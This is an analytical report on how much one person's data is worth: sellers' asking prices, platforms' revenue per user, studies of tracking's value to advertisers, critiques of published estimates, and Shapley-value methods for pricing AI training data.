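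Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that "paradox" is the wrong name for this behaviour because uncertainty can explain it. People don't know who will get their data, how it will be used or how likely any harm is, so it can be quite reasonable to take a definite benefit now. A common alternative explanation is that people plan to protect their privacy but give in to temptation because the reward is immediate and the harm is far off.

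The two explanations make different predictions about what people would pay for. Someone who knows she gives in to temptation should want to commit herself early, as people do when they keep junk food out of the house, while someone who lacks information should want to wait until she knows more. Cofone tested this on 357 Americans who had filled in a short survey. They could have a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite Starbucks drink. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more details about the website. The voucher arrived at the same time whether they chose immediately or waited.

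| | $5 voucher, chose now | $7 voucher, chose now | Chose later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for either | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

When waiting to decide cost a dollar, 14.4 percent of people still waited, and when deciding early cost a dollar, 10 percent paid to lock in the private voucher. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and therefore that uncertainty matters more than temptation.

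This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 14.4 and 10 percent are 17 and 12 people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The biggest change in the table is the rise in waiting from 22 to 61 percent, but people in that group got a voucher worth a dollar more if they waited. That gave anyone who didn't mind answering an email a reason to wait, whether or not they wanted more information about the website. Cofone also deliberately chose some of the most harmless personal data, a name and a favourite drink, and people might behave differently with their medical records.

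Still, the uncertainty account fits well with other evidence. In the experiment by Collis and colleagues, many people with low prices raised them after learning a single fact about the money involved. They would have had no reason to do so if they already knew what they were selling and simply couldn't resist the cash. If Cofone is right, a low price may mean only that the seller can't picture what might go wrong. Cofone wants the law to require clearer information and to let people revisit earlier decisions, for example through the right to have old information about them removed (the "right to be forgotten"). Letting people revisit a one-off sale is difficult because data is worth less to a buyer if the seller can take it back. Without that right, though, sellers must set a price today for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

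### Who asks for least

Some groups ask for much less than others. In the study by Collis and colleagues, the median price for a Facebook archive was $1,000 among White participants and $500 among Black participants. It was $1,000 among men and $558 among women. People on low incomes asked for as little as half of what people on high incomes did. The gaps by race and sex remained after the researchers accounted for income, education, age, use of Facebook and beliefs about privacy.

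These gaps do not seem to reflect what the data is worth to buyers. Collis and colleagues point to evidence that advertisers pay more to reach women than men, even though women asked for less. Women, Black participants and people on low incomes were also more likely to raise their prices after hearing about the $400, which narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Part of the difference therefore probably comes from not knowing how much money others make.

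Lin and Strulov-Shlain similarly found that people who asked for less tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. They were also more easily swayed by the design of the form, so a company that picks the most effective design gets the largest discount from the people who already asked for the least. In the Spanish auctions, however, Carrascal and colleagues found no significant link between income and bids, and more educated people asked for less for their clicks on most kinds of site. Their study had only 168 participants, all in one country, so it was less likely to detect a modest effect of income.

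None of these studies followed people through the loss of a job. Their asking prices probably fall when that happens, though this is partly a guess. Someone with rent due on Friday has more reason to accept $50 than she did when she was earning $1,232 a week, even if she minds selling her data just as much. Cofone notes that standard models of how people weigh present and future rewards leave out an immediate need for cash, which losing a job creates.

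Losing a job could also raise a seller's price. Her recent data may show that she is out of work, and a lender or landlord could use this against her, which increases the instrumental part of her price. In an experiment by Huberman, Adar and Fine (2005) that Cofone cites, people asked for more money to reveal their weight or age when they thought it was undesirable, even though revealing it had no direct consequences. But a seller can only charge for the risk if she thinks of it, while her need for cash is obvious to her. For most people, that need probably lowers the price more than the risk raises it.

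This is a problem for using data sales to make up for lost wages. If a buyer negotiates with each person separately and pays the minimum that person will accept, the people who need the money most will tend to get the least. Collis and colleagues warn that data dividends based on individual valuations could make existing inequalities worse. Paying everyone the same price would avoid this, because someone willing to accept $500 would receive as much as someone who insisted on $1,000.

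### From an asking price to an income

An asking price is the least a seller would accept, so browsing data might be worth more than the median of €7, and there may be no buyers at the median of $750. *Selling Off Privacy at Auction* compares the Spanish asking price with the prices companies got for items of people's browsing history in automated advertising auctions, which were often less than $0.0005 each. The €7 was worth about $10 at the time, so at $0.0005 a sale, a company would have had to sell the item 20,000 times to cover it, or about 110 times a day for the six months of use that Carrascal and colleagues specified.

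Most of the prices are for a one-off sale. The table converts the prices to yearly income, assuming that buyers would pay them, that people could renew a six-month deal at the same price, and that a lump sum would earn 4 percent interest.

| Data | Typical asking price | Payment | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a web page (Carrascal and colleagues) | €7 | Every six months | €14 |
| Age, address, salary and similar details (Carrascal and colleagues) | €25 | Every six months | €50 |
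| Facebook data (Benndorf and Normann) | €19 | Once | €0.76 |
| Whole Facebook archive (Collis and colleagues) | $750 | Once | $30 |
| Information from Messenger texts (Prince and Wallsten, hypothetical) | $5 | Monthly | $60 |

Somebody who sold everything in the table at these prices would get less than $200 a year. An American worker on median pay who loses her job in a growing economy still earns about $6,400 a year less long afterwards, so the sales would replace about 3 percent of her loss. She could ask for more, as a quarter of the people in the Facebook study did. But $10,000 for her archive would bring in only $400 a year, and she would have to sell it for $160,000 to cover the whole $6,400.

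## How much do companies earn from one person's data?

The most a company can pay someone for their data over the long run is what it earns from using that data. Large platforms publish their revenue and user numbers, so anyone can calculate the average revenue per user. It is much harder to work out how much of that revenue a company would lose without the data.

### Meta's accounts per user

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion, nearly 98 percent of it from advertising. In June, an average of 3.6 billion people a day used at least one of its apps, which include Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Dividing each line of the accounts by that number shows how much Meta earned and spent per person.

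| Second quarter of 2026 | Per daily user |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.89 |
| Cost of revenue (mostly running the services) | $3.15 |
| Research and development | $6.02 |
| Marketing and sales | $0.95 |
| Administration, including legal costs | $1.56 |
| Operating income | $5.22 |

Some of these costs have little to do with the apps. The division that makes virtual reality headsets lost $4.6 billion, or $1.28 per user. Without that loss, operating income would have been $6.50 per user.

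Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had 3.64 billion daily users, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), so revenue rose to $17.75 per user. Operating income per user fell to $3.57, but only because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with 48 states over teenagers' mental health. It would otherwise have been $6.29. In the year to September 2026, revenue was about $67 per user and operating income about $22, using Meta's annual results for the last quarter of 2025.

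These averages hide very large differences between countries. Meta last published revenue per user by region in 2023. A summary of Proton's article *What’s your data really worth?* gives $217.26 for each Facebook user in the United States and Canada, and $42.34 worldwide. (Those figures count people who used Facebook at least once a month, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer ones.)

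Americans are worth more to advertisers because they have more money to spend, not because they supply five times as much data as everyone else. Suppose one in a thousand people who see an advertisement for a coffee machine buys one. If the maker earns $30 on each machine, showing the advertisement to one person is worth 3 cents. In a poorer country, where the same share of people buy a model that earns the maker $3, it is worth 0.3 cents, even if the platform has just as much data about each person.

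Meta earned an average of $56 per user worldwide in 2025. If Americans still bring in about five times the average, it earned roughly $290 from each American user. This is a rough guess, but it is consistent with the size of the market. IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) puts American social media advertising revenue at $117.7 billion for that year, or about $365 across all networks for each of the country's 322 million internet users.

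If Meta gave an American on median pay all the revenue it earned from her, without deducting its costs, she would recover less than 5 percent of a lasting earnings loss of $6,400 a year. Meta's worldwide average of $67 per person would cover 11 percent of the Philippine call centre worker's lasting loss of about $600 a year. But Americans raise that average, and Meta probably earns much less from the call centre worker.

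### Attention and data

Advertisers mostly pay for a place on a screen that somebody is looking at. Newspapers and billboards sold advertising space for a long time while knowing almost nothing about the people who saw it. Meta also earns more per user when it shows each person more advertisements, even if it learns nothing new about anyone. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the number of advertisements it showed rose by 14 percent while the number of users rose by 3 percent, so the average person saw about 11 percent more advertisements.

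A better way to value the data is to take it away and see how much less advertisers pay. Most studies that do this look at advertising on ordinary websites. Many sites sell advertising space through exchanges, which auction each slot while the page loads. Bidders can recognise a visitor by a third-party cookie, a small file that an advertising company stores in the visitor's browser and can read on other sites. A shoe shop will pay extra to reach a woman who looked at its boots yesterday. Without the cookie, the shop knows only that somebody is reading an article about gardening, and it bids less or stays out of the auction.

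Since 2010, Americans have been able to opt out of this kind of targeting through an industry programme called AdChoices. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found, in transaction records from one exchange, that advertisements shown to people who had opted out brought in 52 percent less than comparable ones shown to others. The advertisements compared had the same position on the page, day, hour, browser and region, and the people who saw them had similar past browsing (Johnson, *Economics of Digital Ad Identity*, lecture slides).

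The loss was about $8.58 in advertising spending per American who opted out, probably per year. If that is 52 percent of the total, advertisers spent about $16.50 on a person they could track and $7.90 on one they couldn't. The study covers display advertising, such as banners on news sites, and excludes advertisements in search results.

Only 0.23 percent of the advertisements went to people who had opted out, and those people tended to know more about technology than most and may have been unusual in other ways too. Google avoided this problem in 2019 by choosing at random whose cookies to disable on the sites of its 500 largest publishers. The publishers' revenue from those visitors fell by 52 percent. AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know* pointed out that this was the same percentage as for people who had opted out. For news sites, the drop was 62 percent,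 perhaps because a story about an election gives an advertiser fewer clues about what a reader might buy than an article about gardening does.

Britain's competition regulator then reanalyzed the British part of Google's data. It excluded people whose browsers already blocked these cookies and counted unsold advertising space as earning zero. These changes raised the estimated loss to as much as 70 percent.

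### Why one study found only 4 percent

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) got a far smaller number from the records of a large American publisher with several websites. Advertisers paid the publisher $1.18 per thousand advertisements shown to people with cookies and $0.74, or 37 percent less, for people without them. But after adjusting for other differences between the two groups, they estimated that the cookie itself was worth only 4 percent of revenue. Another of their models, which Johnson also describes, gives 11 percent.

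Suppose a person sees 50 such advertisements a day, or 18,250 a year. At $1.18 per thousand, the advertisements bring the publisher about $21.50. If the cookie accounts for 4 percent of that, it is worth 86 cents a year, and if it accounts for 52 percent, it is worth about $11.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers held constant. The 11 percent model compares advertisements from the same advertiser shown to the same kind of audience. But one of the main effects of a cookie is to bring in a different advertiser, such as a shoe shop that wants yesterday's visitor back. Comparing the shop only with itself misses the money the publisher loses when the shop doesn't bid. But a study that adjusts for too little will attribute to the cookie differences that have other causes. Google avoided this second problem by choosing visitors at random, which is a good reason to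 give its result more weight, even though Google had a commercial interest in showing that cookies were valuable.

Knowing who its visitors are may also matter less to a well-known site, which can sell ad space on its reputation, than to an obscure one. Johnson concludes from the studies as a whole that being able to identify people makes advertising revenue two to three times as high. That would mean the data accounts for half to two thirds of that revenue.

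However, nearly all of these studies measure what happens when advertisers can't track a few people but can still track everyone else, so they can shift their spending to the people they still recognise. If tracking ended for everybody, much of that money would presumably return to the untracked visitors. Some theoretical models even predict higher prices, because advertisers that can't tell people apart compete for the same ones. Johnson expects total spending to shrink, since some advertisers need to know who bought what, and expects the largest publishers and the platforms where people sign in to get a larger share of what remains.

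The European Union came close to running this test when it restricted tracking under a 2002 directive. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) found that advertisements there became 65 percent less effective. They measured effectiveness by surveying people on whether they intended to buy the product, so they didn't measure lost revenue.

Results from websites may also not apply to a company like Meta, which knows what people do inside its own apps even when it cannot follow them elsewhere. Facebook reported in 2020 that publishers' revenue fell by more than half when it stopped personalising the advertisements it placed in other companies' apps, but that test covered only advertisements for installing apps.

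Apple created a larger test in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Aridor and Che (2024), cited in the Web3 Foundation's *The Hidden Price of Free* (2026), found that Facebook's ad targeting became materially worse. Meta's revenue was still 28 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The company has evidently replaced some of the lost data or found other ways to grow.

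If tracking made up the same share of Meta's revenue as it seems to for websites, the data would account for 4 to 52 percent of the $290 Meta earns from an American each year, or $12 to $150. Even the upper figure is less than 3 percent of the $6,400 loss.

### An estimate of $6,563 a year

Some published estimates are many times higher. In May 2026, the Web3 Foundation, which supports decentralised alternatives to the big platforms, said the average American is worth $6,563 a year in "data-derived commercial value". That would cover all of the lasting loss for a worker on median pay.

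The estimate covers 129 companies, which the foundation drew from two Forbes lists, one of the world's largest public companies and one of AI start-ups. For each company and each source of revenue, it calculates

R × (1 + ψ)

where R is the company's American revenue from that source and ψ is the share of that revenue that the foundation attributes to AI using people's data. It adds up the results and divides by the number of American internet users, 322 million.

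The foundation gives the example of a company with $100 of advertising revenue and a ψ of 0.55. The formula values the data at $155, although one would expect it to be worth $55 at most. The $55 above the company's revenue represents benefits that don't appear in its accounts, such as training data for future models and the advantage of having more users than competitors. The foundation doesn't measure these benefits separately. It assumes they are as large as the share of revenue that comes from AI, and calls this a "first-order proxy".

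This unbooked value isn't the main reason for the high total. The foundation tested how the result changes when ψ rises by 0.10 for one source of revenue at a time. Because the formula is linear, the change must equal a tenth of the revenue per person from that source. For subscriptions, the change is $352.76, so the formula must include about $3,528 of subscription revenue per American. The same calculation for the other sources breaks the whole estimate down by source.

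| Part of the estimate | Per American per year |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $3,528 |
| Advertising | $790 |
| Contracts with businesses | $616 |
| Marketplace fees | $567 |
| Access to AI models and other software | $245 |
| Other revenue and cost savings | $216 |
| Value that isn't in the accounts | $601 |
| Total | $6,563 |

More than 90 percent of the estimate is therefore ordinary revenue and a small amount of cost savings, and over half is subscriptions. The list of companies suggests that this revenue includes insurance premiums and phone bills. The foundation puts the car insurer Progressive at $3,325 per American user, the health insurer UnitedHealth at $2,276 and the phone company AT&T at $838, compared with $556 for Google and $286 for Meta. Insurers use personal data to set their prices, but people pay them for cover, just as they pay AT&T for a phone connection. Insurers also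 spend much of their income on claims.

The foundation's headline calculation leaves out its figures for how much of each company's revenue depends on data about people. The foundation uses those figures in a stricter estimate, which counts only revenue that comes from AI using human data and divides it among everyone whose data a company holds, including people who never signed up. The result is $236.52 per person a year. If ψ is 0.10 lower for every source of revenue, the estimate falls to $57, and if ψ is 0.10 higher, it rises to $416. The estimate isn't very precise, but it is at least an attempt to measure what companies earn from people's data.

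Adding companies to the list also almost always raises the headline figure. Once the list includes a couple of large platforms, the number of users reaches its limit of 322 million, but each new company still adds revenue. A list of 300 companies would therefore produce a higher "value of your data" than a list of 129, even though nobody's data would have changed.

Two of the estimates also appear to have misplaced decimal points. One table in the main paper gives the high estimate for Americans as $85,273, while the Web3 Foundation's own technical methodology gives $8,526.93. The main paper also values a European's data at $1,604 in one table and $16,045 in another. An AI system with web search gathered all the inputs, and it had no audited accounts or similar filings for a third of the companies. For 55 of the 129 companies, the low, middle and high estimates came out in the wrong order,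 so the foundation re-sorted them before publishing.

The foundation says that readers should take its support for decentralised technology into account, and that it doesn't consider $6,563 owed to each person. But it also compares 60 years of these payments to the price of a house, so readers could easily mistake the figure for money that someone could collect.

### Proton's $1,605

A month earlier, Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, had estimated that the average American generates $1,605 a year in advertising value for Google. Its estimate at least sticks to advertising. Proton built 54,000 imaginary profiles that differ by age, gender, place and device, and gave each one searches that seemed typical of that stage of life. It then applied the prices that advertisers pay per click to reach such people. In essence, the value of a profile is

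n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

where n is how often the person is expected to click on a given kind of advertisement and p is the price of a click. Both numbers matter, but only the prices come from real auctions. The searches are assumptions.

PPC Land (2026) reports that the average price per click was $5.26 in 2025. At that price, a person would have to click on about 305 advertisements a year to be worth $1,605. The most valuable profile, a man aged 35 to 44 in Bozeman, Montana, who makes expensive business searches on a desktop computer, is worth $17,929. Even at $6 a click, he would have to click on about eight advertisements every day to be worth that much.

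Proton says its figures are a ceiling on what the market would pay, not Google's actual revenue from any user. The median profile is worth only $760. Proton averaged across profiles, so unless it weighted each one by how many people fit it, a few profiles of wealthy desktop users in expensive towns could raise the average too much.

The size of the whole market is a useful check on both estimates. American internet advertising revenue, across all search engines, social networks, video services and websites, was $294.6 billion in 2025, according to IAB, an industry body. That is about $915 per internet user. Search advertising made up 38.8 percent of it, or about $355 per user. Proton's average for Google alone is more than four times that $355. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $194 billion in the United States in 2025, or about $600 per internet user, including revenue from cloud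 computing and subscriptions.

The Web3 Foundation's estimate, multiplied by 322 million people, comes to $2.1 trillion, seven times the country's entire internet advertising revenue. The estimate's advertising component of $790 is quite reasonable, and the problem is everything added to it.

Proton's earlier estimate of at least $700 a year relied on the public accounts of Google and Facebook and is easier to believe, though it also measures revenue rather than the value of the data alone. Proton sells email accounts to people who don't want Google to profit from their data, so it has a commercial reason to publish large numbers. This may explain why it promotes $1,605 more than $760, though it doesn't make its numbers wrong.

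If the American advertising industry paid out all of its revenue, $915 per person, and kept nothing to cover its costs, the money would replace about 14 percent of the lasting earnings loss of a displaced worker on median pay.

### What buyers and subscribers pay

Data brokers collect records about people from many places and sell them to advertisers, insurers and others. Because they sell data without advertising space, their prices don't mix the value of the data with the value of people's attention. The Web3 Foundation acknowledges that fragments of a person's identity may sell for little more than the price of a coffee, which is hard to reconcile with a value of $6,563 a year.

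Items of browsing history are cheaper still, often selling for $0.0005 or less, but companies sell a great many of them. Two privacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 that Google's auction system sends out data about Americans about 31 billion times a day, PPC Land reports. That is about 96 times a day for each internet user. If each transmission earned $0.0005, the total would be about $18 per person per year. Most probably earn nothing, because many companies receive the data and only one wins the auction. Still, the total is in the same range as the $16.50 that advertisers seem to have spent on each person in the study by Johnson and colleagues.

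In 2023, Meta also offered Europeans Facebook without advertisements for €9.99 a month, or about €120 a year. The summary of *What's your data really worth?* takes this price to mean that Meta values a user more highly than its average revenue per user implies.

The fee has other possible explanations. The people most willing to pay for an ad-free service tend to be those with money to spend, whom advertisers most want to reach. A company that charged them only its average ad revenue per user would lose money on them. Meta might also have set the price high so that most people would choose the free version, protecting its advertising business. And subscribers get a more pleasant app as well as more privacy, so the fee doesn't measure what their data alone is worth to them or to Meta.

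### Does a person who loses her job become less valuable?

Advertisers pay to reach people who are likely to buy things, so someone whose income falls should eventually be worth less to them. There is little direct evidence of how much less. Proton's model gives some idea of how this might happen, although the differences in it partly reflect Proton's assumptions about what people search for.

In that model, a person on a desktop computer is worth 4.9 times as much as the same person on an Android phone, because advertisers take a desktop as a sign that the person is at work and ready to spend. Searches for business software and investment accounts are among the most valuable. Someone who loses an office job may lose both the desktop computer and the reason to search for business software, which would make their data worth less. Advertisers also pay less in towns with lower incomes and fewer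 local firms competing for customers, and it may be hard to find another job in these towns.

Her value could rise for a while, however, if she looked for an employment lawyer, a loan or a training course. A click on an advertisement for legal services cost $8.58 on average in 2025, according to PPC Land, compared with $1.60 for arts and entertainment. So advertisers might pay more to reach her in the week after the layoff than when she was looking for concert tickets. Some of them would be lenders who profit from her being short of money.

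Over the longer term, lower spending probably matters more. If her advertising value fell by 10 percent along with her pay, Meta would earn about $261 a year from her instead of $290. The $29 difference is trivial next to the $6,400 she would lose in pay, but it shows that a share of the advertising revenue each person generates would pay them most while they were doing well. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, pays people when they lose their income.

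## Why is one person's data worth so little when everyone's is worth so much?

A company can earn billions of dollars from its users' data and lose almost nothing when one user withdraws hers, because it could learn most of the same things from other people's data.

### The hundredth household

Suppose a maker of coffee machines wants to know how much the average household in a town would pay for one. It starts with only a rough idea. Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty as a variance, which here is 1. The purchase records of any one household give the company an estimate, but a noisy one, because every household has its quirks. The variance of the noise is also 1. After the company combines the records of n households, the variance that remains is

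1/(1 + n)

One household's records cut the variance from 1 to 1/2, a second household's cut it to 1/3, and a hundred households' cut it to 1/101. The nth household therefore removes 1/n − 1/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n(n + 1)). If an exact answer would be worth $1,000 to the company, and a partial answer is worth as much of the $1,000 as the share of the variance it removes, the data has these values:

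| Household | Value its data adds | Total value so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $500 | $500 |
| 2nd | $167 | $667 |
| 3rd | $83 | $750 |
| 10th | $9.09 | $909 |
| 100th | $0.10 | $990 |

The households' records are all equally good, so the company loses the same 10 cents whichever household refuses to sell. The marginal value of every household's data is therefore 10 cents, including that of the first to sell. If the company pays each household that much, it spends $9.90 on data worth $990, or 1 percent of its value. With n households, their combined share is 1/n, so a million households would split about a tenth of a cent.

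### How one person's sale lowers the price of another's data

A buyer will pay at most the marginal value of a person's data. The lowest price a seller will accept can also fall when other people sell, because their data already reveals something about her. Economists call this effect a data externality.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from its users. The platform wants to predict something about each user, such as her tastes, and makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer for her data. The better it predicts, the more it earns and the more privacy she loses.

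Suppose two sisters, Rosa and Elena, have tastes with a correlation of 0.9. If the platform knew everything about one sister, it would gain $100 and she would lose $200. If only Rosa sells her data, it removes half of the platform's uncertainty about her, so she will want $100, half of her full loss. But it also removes about 40 percent of the uncertainty about Elena, who gets nothing. Elena's own data would then remove only another 22 percent of the original uncertainty about her, so she will sell it for $44. Once Elena sells, Rosa will accept $44 too, for the same reason.

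In general, if v is what a user would lose by becoming fully predictable and ρ is the correlation, someone who sells alone wants v/2, while two people who both sell each accept

v(2 − ρ²)²/(2(4 − ρ²))

The platform gets both sisters' data for $89, which is less than Rosa's alone would have cost. The information is worth about $125 to the platform. Each sister loses about $125 worth of privacy and gets $44 for it. Both would have been better off if neither had sold, but neither can stop the other from selling.

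The model makes strong assumptions. The platform knows how much each user values her privacy, users share either everything or nothing, and their traits follow a normal distribution with known correlations. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that when an offer could lead to more than one outcome, the platform gets the one it prefers. At any price between $44 and $100, the sisters would both refuse if each expected the other to refuse. They sell only because neither can count on the other to refuse, and a data union would have to solve that problem.

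In the model, the market works well if the data of the people who value their privacy most is uncorrelated with everyone else's, because then other people's data reveals nothing about them. Otherwise, even fairly weak correlations can make a data market do more harm than good, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't fix this.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, make the loss of privacy more concrete. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a shop, which uses it to set prices. Consumers lose money because the shop can charge more when it knows they would pay more. The intermediary has to pay each consumer only for the extra harm her own data does:

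⅜(G − G₋ᵢ)

G is the share of the variation in what a consumer would pay that the shop can explain using everyone's data, and G₋ᵢ is the share it can explain without hers. If all consumers have the same tastes and each one's data is a noisy measure of those tastes, G is n/(1 + n), as in the coffee machine example. The table scales the model so that perfect data about a consumer is worth $25 to the shop.

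| Consumers who sell | Paid to each | Paid to all of them | Paid by the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.75 | $18.75 | $12.50 |
| 2 | $6.25 | $12.50 | $33.33 |
| 10 | $0.34 | $3.41 | $227 |
| 100 | $0.004 | $0.37 | $2,475 |

With one consumer, the intermediary would lose money, so there would be no trade. With two, it makes a profit, and as more join, its total payment for data shrinks while its revenue grows. Bergemann and colleagues prove a more general result for consumers whose tastes differ somewhat: as the number of consumers rises, the payment to each approaches zero, and the total never exceeds a fixed limit. They assume a single intermediary, consumers who look alike at the outset and agree to share before they know what their data will show, and the outcome that is best for the intermediary. But even if the intermediary has to win consumers over one at a time, paying the first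 as if nobody else would sell, total payments grow only with the logarithm of the number of consumers.

Both models offer another explanation for why people accept low prices for their data. Someone who sells her clicks for a few euros may reason, correctly, that the buyer could guess most of them from other people's data. This explanation fits less well with the median of $750 that people wanted for a Facebook archive, perhaps because nobody else's data reveals what is in a person's private messages.

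### Learning about people and learning about a person

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the payments to consumers disappear only if the shop gets the data without names and charges everyone the same price. If it gets names and sets a personal price for each consumer, other people's data is no longer a good substitute for a consumer's own. In that case, if half the variation in what people would pay comes from personal taste, each consumer gets at least $4.69, however many others sell their data.

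This distinction helps explain why personal data seems to be worth dollars in advertising and fractions of a cent in AI training. An advertiser wants to know whether a particular woman looked at boots yesterday. When Americans opted out of tracking, advertisers spent $8.58 less on each of them, although they could still track almost everyone else, so the marginal value of one person's data wasn't close to zero. A developer training a language model mostly wants to know how people in general write and reason, so another woman's posts will do nearly as well.

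### Dividing the total instead

Paying everyone the marginal value leaves 99 percent of the money in the coffee machine example with the company. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that dates from 1953, shares out all of it. It imagines the contributors arriving one by one, credits each with what she adds on arrival, and averages this over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(Sᵢ and i) − V(Sᵢ)]

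The sum covers all n! orders, Sᵢ is the group that arrives before person i, and V is the value of a group's data.

With three households, the first to arrive adds $500, the second $167 and the third $83. Across all possible orders, each household comes first, second and third equally often, so its Shapley value is the average of the three amounts, $250. With a hundred households, each gets $9.90, about a hundred times its marginal value. When contributors are interchangeable, the Shapley formula splits the money equally.

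The rule for dividing the money matters more when the households aren't interchangeable. Suppose two of the three are a couple who live apart but share one shopping account, so their records are identical. The three households' data is now worth only $667 in total. The company loses nothing if just one member of the couple withdraws, so the marginal value of each one's data is zero. Their Shapley values are $194 each, and the third household's is $278, so under the Shapley rule both members of the couple are still paid for information that the company needs from only one of them.

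The Shapley value is the only rule that always pays out the whole total, gives equal contributors equal amounts, gives nothing to those who add nothing, and gives each contributor the same amount whether separate tasks are valued one at a time or together. It determines how to divide a sum of money, but it doesn't make a buyer pay that sum. The coffee machine company has no reason to pay a household $9.90 when going without that household's data would lose it 10 cents.

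Paying people by Shapley value also doesn't prevent the payments from shrinking. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) shows that as more people from the same population join, a contributor's Shapley value falls roughly in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the number of contributors. Going from 100 contributors to a million cuts it by a factor of more than 3,000. The value also depends on how much data she has, and it falls even faster if her data doesn't differ from everyone else's in a way that matters for the task.

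### Shapley values for AI models

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied the rule to machine learning by defining V as how well a model performs after training on a group's data. One of its motivating examples is how to pay a thousand patients whose medical histories help predict heart disease.

An exact calculation takes too much computation because it requires training a model on every possible combination of contributors, and 100 people can be combined in more than a million trillion trillion ways. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders for adding the data and stopped following each one when further data barely improved the model.

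Some of the Shapley values were negative. In a test that used records from 22 British health centres to predict colon cancer, Nottingham's data made the model worse. Older people are generally more likely to get the disease, but in the Nottingham records, patients with and without the diagnosis were of similar ages. A scheme that paid strictly by Shapley value would charge the Nottingham patients for contributing their data.

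Even with sampling, the method requires far too many training runs for a large language model. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found a way to use only one. A model learns in many small steps, each adjusting it to do better on a batch of texts. They estimated how much each text's part of the adjustment helped the model on a set of test texts, then added up these estimates over the whole run. The simplest version takes hardly any extra time. A more precise version, which also lowers the value of texts that are nearly copies of each other, roughly doubles the training time.

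They tried it on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and found that about 16 percent of the training texts had negative values. Without those texts, the model needed about 25 percent fewer steps to reach the same performance. When they tested on mathematical writing, research papers were worth far more than their share of the training data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that writers may deserve a share of the payment even when a model doesn't reproduce their words. They tested the model on a made-up story about a musician. Out of about 320,000 training texts, a Wikipedia article about a different musician ranked around 140th for its contribution to the model's performance on the story, even though the article and the story had almost no wording in common.

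The method is still far from paying individuals. Nobody has computed a Shapley value for each of the millions of people whose writing goes into a leading model, and recent work is much smaller in scale. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) divides credit for preference data among nine sources. It covers all 512 combinations of sources, but approximates most of them from models trained on one source each. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) estimates shares from 64 random orders, using small stand-in models. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), the largest models in this line of research are about the size of Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and researchers only fine-tune them on small datasets. The same paper reports that choosing training data by its Shapley values gives substantially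 worse results than a newer method.

### Pay that depends on chance

Training a model involves randomness, such as in the order of the data, and this can affect the result more than a single contribution does. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) estimated Shapley values for 20 images five times, changing only the random part of the training. The correlation between the rankings averaged 0.038, where 1 is perfect agreement, so an image near the top in one run could easily be near the bottom in the next. Marginal values were even less stable, with a correlation of 0.001.

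One proposed alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other contributors and is much less sensitive to noise. But Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total value of the data, so they are better for ranking data than for dividing money.

Calculating the values during a single run avoids the disagreement between runs, but a contributor's pay would still depend on details of that run that had nothing to do with her.

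The value assigned to each person's data also depends on the test used to measure the model's performance. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that adding noise to the test examples pushes everyone's values towards zero. *Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that sellers may disagree about what the test should be, and that dishonest ones may tailor their data to it. A doctor could reasonably want the model tested on medical questions, and a novelist could reasonably want it tested on stories.

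These problems are serious for paying each person exactly what her data contributed. They matter less for dividing money among a few large groups, because random differences tend to average out over many people, and they matter less for a flat payment, which needs no measurement.

### When more data stays valuable

In the coffee machine example, the company's error falls in proportion to 1/n. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that language models improve more slowly, following a power law in the amount of data with an exponent typically between 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of a, the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to n⁻ᵃ. Doubling the data therefore typically removes 19 to 29 percent of that part, compared with about half in the example.

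When improvement is slower, the last contributor still adds something. The effect is large in relative terms, as the imaginary social network with 100 million users and a $60 million yearly licence fee shows. The table assumes that the fee equals the full value of the posts and that each user contributes the same amount.

| How the error falls | Total if everyone gets the marginal value | Per user per year |
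|---|---|---|
| 1/n, as in the coffee machine example | $0.60 | Almost nothing |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | $3,000 | $0.00003 |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | $72,000 | $0.0007 |
| Equal split of the whole fee | $60 million | $0.60 |

At the lower exponent, each user would get 120,000 times as much as in the coffee machine example, but still less than a tenth of a cent.

These exponents may not be a good guide to how much money data is worth. Researchers have measured them only up to the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of text on the public internet, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond that. A small improvement in a model can also be worth a great deal if it makes a product good enough to sell for the first time. Settling the question would require a dataset showing what data each AI company trains on, how well its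 models perform and how much revenue they bring in, but no such dataset is public.

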